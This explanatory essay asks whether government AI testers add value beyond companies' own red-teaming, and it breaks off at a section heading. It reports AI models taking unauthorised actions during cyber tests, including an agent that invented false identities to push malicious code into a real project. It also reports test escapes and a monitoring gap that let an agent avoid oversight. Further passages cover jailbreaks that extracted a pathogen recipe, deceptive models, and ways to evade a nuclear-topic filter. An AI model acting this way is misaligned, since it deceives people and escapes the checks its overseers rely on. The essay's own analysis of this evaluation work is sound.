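# Do government evaluators add value beyond AI companies' own red-teaming?

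## Who tests frontier AI models, and what is the dispute about?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model that can tidy up a spreadsheet may also help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen, so the companies that build frontier models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Since late 2023, the British and American governments have set up their own bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test many of the same models. People disagree about how much the government testing adds to the companies' own.

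### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, one UK AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, UK AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In many hacking tests, evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model software tools, and score it on whether it finds the flag.

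Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans a company uses to try to stop people misusing those abilities. Testers check them by attacking them, which is one form of red-teaming. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The New York Times describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Red teams most want to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model past its safeguards for nearly all requests in a harmful category. The time it takes to find one is a rough measure of how good the safeguards are. Computer Weekly reported that for UK AISI's red team this time had risen from minutes to several hours over a few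 generations of models.

Safeguards interfere with capability tests. When a model refuses to answer questions about anthrax, testers learn very little about how well it could answer them. Companies therefore sometimes give testers a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed.

Even then a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. The AI Security Institute conceded in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from its first year, that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. This is one reason a second tester could matter, since two competent teams can test the same model for the same danger and get different results.

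### The testers

The company's own staff do the internal testing. They can start while the model is still in training, they know how the company built it, and the company pays them.

Everything else is external testing by private or government evaluators. Private evaluators are non-governmental testers and auditors such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Government evaluators are state bodies that test frontier models with their own staff. In a podcast interview, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, counted ten AI safety institutes or similar offices around the world. Only the EU's AI Office was a regulator, and the rest were government-backed scientific offices. The British and American offices have done the testing that is in dispute.

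The British institute came first. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. That November he announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer. *Our 2025 year in review*, by Beaumont (2025), who was director by then, puts the total at more than 30 by the end of 2025.

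On 14 February 2025 the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Beaumont links the new name to a "more focused remit", but much of the work continued. In May 2026 The New York Times listed the institute's subjects as cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, all of which the institute had been studying in 2024. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding.

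The American body has had three names. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and established it the following February inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned it into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised "censorship and regulations" imposed in the guise of national security. In it, Lutnick told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.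 "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is the most useful name to remember, because the body signed most of its testing agreements under it.

CAISI is a small office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. Based on the British headcount, CAISI has perhaps thirty people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's figure is $15 million because it includes a federal loan.

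Neither body can make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on companies' goodwill. Ilott and Leung wrote in late 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In the summer of 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the voluntary system, though he declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Under this system, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given UK AISI their recent core models for pre-deployment testing (testing before release).

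American access is also voluntary, and since June 2026 it has had two tracks. An executive order that month required national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before any "trusted partner" outside government gets them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it.

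### The May 2026 agreements

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and that it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the Trump administration's directives. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after release, and joint research.

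By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure combines tests done before and after release, and the announcement names no models or findings, so it indicates only how much testing CAISI did. The terms of access are more informative. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

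CAISI's remit is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so that last provision probably means that CAISI deals with the companies while other agencies supply the classified information. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI's predecessor founded in November 2024 and chaired, connects CAISI with those agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members: the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA, ten national laboratories, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop test methods together, run joint red-teaming exercises, and assess risks in areas ranging from nuclear and radiological security to conventional military uses.

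The arrangement is less settled than it sounds in the announcement. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed a section about the three agreements from its website that same month without explanation. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

### Two views of what this is for

The first argument for government testing is that governments have information companies lack. To judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know who is trying to build one and where they get stuck. *Early lessons* notes that working this out in detail often requires "highly sensitive information" about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Companies cannot lawfully hold much of this information, nuclear weapons design being the clearest example, and they could not make up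 for the lack of it by spending more on red-teaming.

Companies may also find it safer to share models with a government that has secure facilities and secrecy laws than with other outside testers. A company would be foolish to give a competitor an unreleased model with its refusals removed, and might hesitate to give one to a contractor who also works for competitors. Several companies have chosen to share their models with a government evaluator, which can therefore run the same tests on all of them, year after year. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 could track models' progress from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025 because the institute had tested several companies' models throughout that period.

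Another argument for government testing is independence. A company that tests its own model just before a launch has a financial interest in the result. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times. On this view, a government would need its own testers even if every company tested perfectly, because ministers have to decide whether to legislate, or warn hospitals and banks, and they should not have to rely on a vendor's word.

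Someone who accepts nearly all of this could still think that much government testing wastes the government's time. The attack that got the anthrax recipe took an algorithm and some patience, and nothing in The New York Times' account suggests that it required classified knowledge. The company could have run the attack earlier, with more computing power and with knowledge of the model's training that the British researchers do not get. It could also afford the work. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Ilott and Leung themselves write that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

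One objection to government testing is that AI companies should pay for their own testing, as drug makers pay for their own clinical trials. When government red-teamers find a vulnerability and the company patches it, the public has paid for a private firm's product testing. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, says of the companies that "they actually strengthen their system with us". He means this as a recommendation, but a critic could read it as evidence that companies are getting a service they should pay for. A company that counts on free expert testing may also do less of its own, and cleared government scientists who test for ordinary jailbreaks have less time for work that requires their clearance.

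Adding government tests to the companies' own also gives powerful models more chances to take unauthorised actions while their protections are off. UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests over four days in July 2026, with internet access allowed and the companies' cyber filters disabled. Models took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those tests, eWeek reports. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm. Company testing carries the same risk, as OpenAI and Meta reported escapes from tests of their own models that summer.

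When Kevin Frazier interviewed Knight, he raised the sceptic's question of why the government shouldn't just rely on the labs. Her main answer was that many independent researchers lack the computing power for serious safety work, and that the government has money. That is a good reason to prefer a government institute to a university department, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to the companies' own testing, since the companies have more computing power than either. She also argued that so much of the invention now happens in private hands that the state needs to be some sort of counterweight, which is closer to the real disagreement.

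The complaint about duplication also mixes two different charges. One is that governments repeat tests the companies have already done, and the other is that governments do tests the companies should have done but didn't. In the second case, the government's findings may be entirely new and worth having, and the objection is only about who should have paid for the tests.

### Marginal value

Both sides are arguing about marginal value, meaning what a tester adds that nobody would have found, believed or acted on without it. The dispute comes down to three questions.

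1. Did the tester find something new?
2. Did the testing make a result more credible?
3. Did it change a decision?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A government team might find nothing the company had missed and still be useful, if a minister or a foreign ally who had dismissed the company's report believes the government's. It might also find a serious new flaw, only for the company to release the model on schedule anyway.

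A flaw reported by a government tester is a new finding only if the company didn't already know about it and wouldn't soon have found it, and usually only the company can say. How much credibility government testing adds depends on the audience. It adds little for people who already trust the company or who think the tester isn't independent of it. Effects on company decisions should be the easiest to check, since a delayed launch or a patched filter leaves a trace, but companies make these changes for many reasons and don't always give the real one. Totals such as 30 models or 40 evaluations don't show whether government testing found new flaws, added credibility or changed decisions, because they include any tests that merely repeated the company's own.

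## What do governments know that AI companies do not?

Government testers are most likely to find something new where the law keeps companies from knowing what to look for. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because American law treats much of what a tester would need to know as secret from the moment someone works it out.

### Why a company can't mark its own nuclear test

The Atomic Energy Act has a category of secret called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most government secrets are classified by an official's decision, but new information that fits the definition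 of Restricted Data counts as classified until the Energy Department's director of classification rules on it. The energy secretary or deputy secretary can also classify a private company's own work, but must do so in writing and give public notice.

When deciding what nuclear information to classify, officials presume that basic physics and chemistry, most facts about civilian power reactors, and general descriptions of how countries produce nuclear material are unclassified, but that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing the material are secret.

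If a company asks its model how to design part of a nuclear bomb and gets three confident pages back, its staff can see that the model didn't refuse. They can't tell whether the design would work, because the correct answer is classified as Restricted Data. They could mistake nonsense for a dangerous answer, or overlook the one detail a bomb-maker was missing because the answer seemed unremarkable.

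People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in open literature, since their confirmation can do more damage than the original text. The same problem arises with a chatbot's answers, so an AI company can't rely on hiring a physicist with a security clearance to tell it whether those answers are accurate.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for anyone who passes on such data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years for someone who merely has reason to believe the data will serve those ends. An honest safety tester has no such intent, so fear of prosecution is probably a smaller obstacle for companies than not having the data they need to check a model's answers.

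### From a Top Secret cloud to a filter

Anthropic got round this by taking its model to people who have the answers, at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy page on its national security work, NNSA also leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

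The formal partnership began in February 2024, according to the system card, or testing report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Red-teaming began that April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a Top Secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The company did not disclose what they found.

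The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Claude Opus 4 for nuclear risks. Anthropic ran no such tests of its own, so the complaint that governments repeat companies' tests doesn't apply here. According to the system card, NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", to protect nuclear secrets. The public can't tell whether NNSA found a serious danger or nothing worrying.

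Anthropic reported on its research page in August 2025 that, after a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave it a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's own teams could use it. They turned it into a classifier, which labels conversations automatically, much as a spam filter labels emails.

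They then had to check that the filter worked, but NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to show NNSA its users' conversations. So they used made-up conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter, and they repeated the process.

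### What 96% accuracy leaves out

In this preliminary test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the filter passed the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

Those figures are consistent with each other only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. On 300 prompts, that means roughly 219 harmful ones, of which the filter missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones, a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 81.

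A false-alarm rate of a few per cent would matter a great deal in real use, where almost nobody who mentions nuclear weapons is trying to build one. Anthropic has published no real figures, but suppose that 100 in a million conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous. If the filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Its accuracy is still 99%, which is better than in the test, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

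When Anthropic ran the filter on a portion of Claude's traffic, the filter raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

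The filter's miss rate is harder to measure than its false-alarm rate, because a person can read a flagged conversation and see that it is harmless, but a missed one stays unread among millions of others. The synthetic test doesn't help much either, because Anthropic built the filter from NNSA's list and the test from NNSA's examples, and described the test prompts as clear-cut cases. A high score is good evidence that the filter recognizes what is on the list, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a careful attacker who splits one dangerous question into many harmless-looking ones.

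### Would a chatbot's help matter?

Some critics think this work is pointless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the filter has nothing to block.

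Critics can also point to the history of the atomic bomb. The basic science is more than eighty years old, and most of it was never secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that scientists had discovered it openly in the decades before the bomb, and that building a weapon then required infrastructure. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, before today's chatbots existed.

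Infrastructure is still the hard part of building a nuclear weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that testing the physical and computer security of nuclear sites may make more sense than testing AI models. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the problem mathematically and reaches a similar conclusion, that although AI can quickly shorten design work, the supply of material and the laws of physics impose hard limits.

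The argument about material is much stronger than the one about training data, because a model could work out a secret without having read it. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops worried about AI piecing together scattered public facts, and classification rules already cover compilations because public facts can reveal a secret when combined. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* also notes that large models have begun to produce new proofs and reaction mechanisms. Only people who know the secrets can tell whether Claude has reconstructed any of them, so they need to check.

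A small secret can also matter, even when the science around it is public. Mark and Scher recount how physicists in the United States withheld a wartime measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

Still, design help is most useful to those who already have the material or can make it. They are mostly states, which can hire physicists. Secrecy therefore gives governments their biggest advantage over companies on a risk where material is harder to get than knowledge.

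### Biology, chemistry and hacking

The balance of knowledge between governments and AI companies is different for other weapons. In the comparison below, only the nuclear row is based on a legal category, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Risk | What governments keep secret | What specialists outside government know | How far a company could get alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Weapon designs, critical production steps, weaknesses of particular sites | Basic physics, civilian reactors, general production methods | Not far on weapon design |
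| Biological | Intelligence on plots and state programmes, some defensive research | Most of the relevant biology and laboratory skill | Most of the way |
| Chemical | Intelligence on plots and state programmes | Most of the relevant chemistry | Most of the way, if it chose to |
| Cyber | Undisclosed software flaws, classified networks, intelligence on hackers | Most attack techniques | Most of the way, except against classified targets |

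Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 show how much biology testing a company can do with people it hires. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity staff, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times higher. Anthropic had decided beforehand that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that five times would mean significant additional risk.

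Every participant made critical errors. But the score was close enough to the limit, and other test results worrying enough, that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training. The company released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. Three private organisations, SecureBio, Signature Science and Faculty.ai, helped to design other biology tests for it. A government with records of past weapons programmes could presumably have made the marking more accurate, but Anthropic could see without them that the model was nearing the limit.

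Anthropic ran no internal tests for chemical weapons risks on Claude Opus 4 and drew on analysis by UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor. It said it was prioritizing biological risks and did not mention secrecy. The governments were doing work that the company could have funded itself. According to the system card, Anthropic left both nuclear and chemical assessments to governments, but only the nuclear case is good evidence that a government has to do them.

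Hacking differs even more from the nuclear case, because testers can see right away whether an attack worked. They don't need a security clearance to tell whether a model broke into a server. Companies and security firms also employ many people who break into computers for a living.

AI companies cannot test a model on a classified network on their own. In June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive classified government systems during a testing exercise, according to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic had already judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, so the exercise probably revealed more about the networks than about the model, and the officials who defend those networks most needed the results. This may be part of why the NSA, which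 also sets the classified hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409, is so keen on testing. Its deputy director said that the agency wants access to every AI model, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

### What attackers are trying to do

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, distinguished knowledge of how a weapon works from knowledge of who is trying to build one. It directed the Energy Department to develop tests of nuclear risk from AI models, and allowed for these tests to use both Restricted Data and "relevant classified threat information".

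Threat information is the advantage that carries over best to biology, chemistry and hacking. Intelligence agencies may know that a particular group has the equipment for an attack but keeps failing at one step. A tester who knows this can check whether the model helps with that step, instead of testing things the group can already do. Without this information, a company has to guess which questions matter. It can guess reasonably well by asking retired officials and academics, but it won't know when attackers change their plans.

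However, companies have intelligence of their own, and some of it is better than the government's. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but NNSA could not, so the two had to invent conversations for their test. An intelligence agency may know of a plotter who has never used a chatbot, while a company may see a plotter's questions without knowing that they come from one. Governments and companies therefore have reason to share information regularly, since together they could catch threats that either might miss alone. They could do this without the government running any tests.

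### Secrets, clearances and skill

People who defend government testing often fail to distinguish between secret information, security-cleared staff and buildings, and specialist skill. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that national AI institutes can play an important role because they have national security information that the companies lack. That is true of some of their work. But to explain the British institute's success, she quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, and he credits early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff, none of which is secret information. Much of the talent came from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, so the companies have clearly been able to hire such people.

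Companies can buy skill, as Anthropic did for biology, but they cannot buy the secret facts that governments hold. Clearances and secure facilities fall in between, because private firms can do classified work but the government decides which ones. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network. Cleared private testers are therefore possible in principle.

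An agency can hold the secrets a test requires, and be the only body allowed to run it, but still be unable to run it as fast as companies release models. Biden's memorandum gave the Energy Department 120 days to start building a system for rapid testing of AI models. More than a year later, NNSA was still asking for the equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million project that began in December 2025. One reason it gives for the project is that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The money also has to cover wildfire monitoring and software for radiological emergencies.

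### Getting a finding to people who can use it

Most of the engineers who train and filter Claude have no security clearance. If NNSA discovers that the model correctly answers a question about a bomb component, it can't send them the transcript with the correct sentence underlined, because the underlining would reveal the secret. The engineers can't use the finding to change the model unless someone puts it into a form that uncleared people may read.

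NNSA and Anthropic found three ways to share government knowledge while disclosing little. From an overall score, engineers can learn that there is a problem, but little about how to fix it. A list of warning signs is more useful because they can build something from it. Checking labels on made-up prompts is the cleverest of the three, since each answer discloses only whether one conversation is worrying or harmless, yet a few hundred answers can be used to train a filter to distinguish the two.

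If the list is too precise, it becomes a guide to what matters in a bomb, but if it is too vague, the filter flags students. When the filter gives an odd result, an engineer can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or reflects a fact that NNSA knows and can't explain.

A company could also avoid much of this by blocking every conversation that comes near weapon design, which requires no secret knowledge. Anthropic worried that an AI this cautious would refuse to help with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, and NNSA's knowledge let the company block conversations more selectively. If a company is willing to turn away some students with legitimate questions, the government adds less to the safeguard than it first seems to, but the company would still need NNSA to find out whether the model knew anything dangerous.

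The translation was slow, with eighteen months between the start of the partnership and the announcement of the filter. By then Anthropic had moved from Claude 3 Sonnet to the Claude 4 models, so a finding about what the earlier model knew would have been out of date. The filter still applied because it screens conversations and doesn't depend on the version of Claude.

The filter's list will also become outdated, and only NNSA can tell when. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Salem reported that March that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its contracts with the company. If such a review ended the partnership, Anthropic could keep running the filter, but NNSA would no longer tell it what the filter had started to miss.

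## How much access do outside testers need, and who gets it?

NNSA knew which answers would help a bomb-maker, but it could test Claude for them only because Anthropic gave it access. Every outside tester relies on the company for access. How much a tester can find out depends on which parts of the model and the company it can see, and for how long.

### From the public product to the weights

Anyone can test the public product. Doing so shows what an ordinary user can get a model to do, and an attacker would probably start there too. But refusals get in the way of capability tests, and limits on questions per account make it hard to collect enough answers for reliable statistics. Also, anything dangerous a tester finds is already available to everyone else.

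A helpful-only model lets a tester find out what someone who got past the safeguards could do. The company can also switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, and let the tester read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning helps to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or holds back. Even with this access, the tester sees only how the model responds to the questions someone thought to ask.

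With access to documents and staff, outside testers can judge whether the company's own tests were any good. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a biology test. The transcripts might show that the model knew very little, or that the company's testers gave up after one clumsy prompt. The company may also have published only the scores it got with the safeguards on, which make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Companies often share much less than transcripts. In one case, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Staff can also explain what nobody wrote down, including where they think the safety systems are weak.

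A tester with access to internal systems can check whether the safeguards work as the company actually runs them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found an AI agent inside Anthropic could avoid monitoring if someone changed a single setting. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and testers could not have found it by questioning the model from outside.

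The most sensitive thing a company can share is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A tester who can work with the weights can retrain the model to see which abilities emerge, and can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering. This can reveal whether a model is hiding an ability, and what a thief could do with a stolen copy. An interface can allow all this while the weights stay on the company's servers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried this level of access on a closed model.

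Companies can also share some of a model's internal numbers without going that far, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a determined attacker can keep asking. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they already know what wording to look for.

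### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters the tester can switch off | How the safeguards work and perform, which topics training left out, and brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
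| AL2 | Log-probabilities, and retraining on the tester's own data | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Activations and unrestricted retraining methods | Full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

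They match these levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The figure of 20 business days also comes from the Code, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations.

Companies were giving testers much less time than that. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, each a quarter of the minimum for AL1. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements.

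In one to three weeks, testers can run public benchmarks and try known attacks, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong. If a model fails a hacking task because the tester's software crashed, the tester needs time to notice the crash, fix it and rerun the task, or the score will understate the model's ability. A rushed test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability, which is a more serious mistake than reporting one that isn't there.

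The time limits are the weakest part of the proposal. AL2 guarantees no more time than AL1, even though a tester needs longer to retrain a model and study its filters than to ask it questions. A company could share thousands of pages of test results and still learn little from the evaluators if they had only a week to read them.

### How much does it help to see inside?

Companies want to know how much an audit would gain from more access before they reveal trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how deep each probe's access to the model went, how many examples it had, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times.

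In the task most relevant to frontier models, the probes had to detect lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models had to say whether statements were true, and some had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive misjudged a statement it otherwise got right. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With more access, they also received the model's log-probabilities and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer.

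The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company nervous about full access could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by showing them only that layer. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for having no access to hidden layers, and for Mistral, one of the four models, it could do so fully.

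The value of access depended heavily on the task. In another experiment, the probes had to detect a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data they had. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger probes helped more than access to the model's internals. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models.

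With the most data and full access, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor would rarely know in advance which kind to train for. For lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models were close to guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

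None of the three tasks tested for weapons knowledge or hacking ability. In a hacking test, the evidence is the model's behavior, much as in the fairness task. The tester would probably learn more from many attempts with a helpful-only model than from looking at its activations. This changes if the model deliberately does badly, because the tester then has to detect a kind of lie.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that won't reveal a model's internals could negotiate with auditors to give them more queries or computing power instead. This would be reasonable, but many testers were getting few queries and little computing power.

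### The complaints of July 2026

In July 2026, some testers said companies had sharply cut the time they gave them before release, in some cases from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company limited the number of requests they could send through it. They quickly reached the limit and couldn't finish large evaluations before the model came out.

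The one-week testing periods for Anthropic's models the year before suggest that the testers' complaints had some merit. Most of the complaints were anonymous, though, and testers naturally want more access.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows, the limited connections and the expensive benchmarks on the voluntary system. Because companies can refuse access, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes a harsh report or demands another two weeks risks being refused access next time.

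Money was a problem too. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a private evaluation company, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. This is one of the few cases where a government's secrets could improve an ordinary hacking test. An intelligence agency that already knew of suitable flaws could build the test without buying any, if it were willing to show them to an AI model.

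Government testers have also been short of time. UK AISI and Apollo Research each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American executive order of June 2026 allows longer for models with the strongest hacking abilities, up to 30 days, which is roughly the four working weeks in the European code.

### Working inside the company

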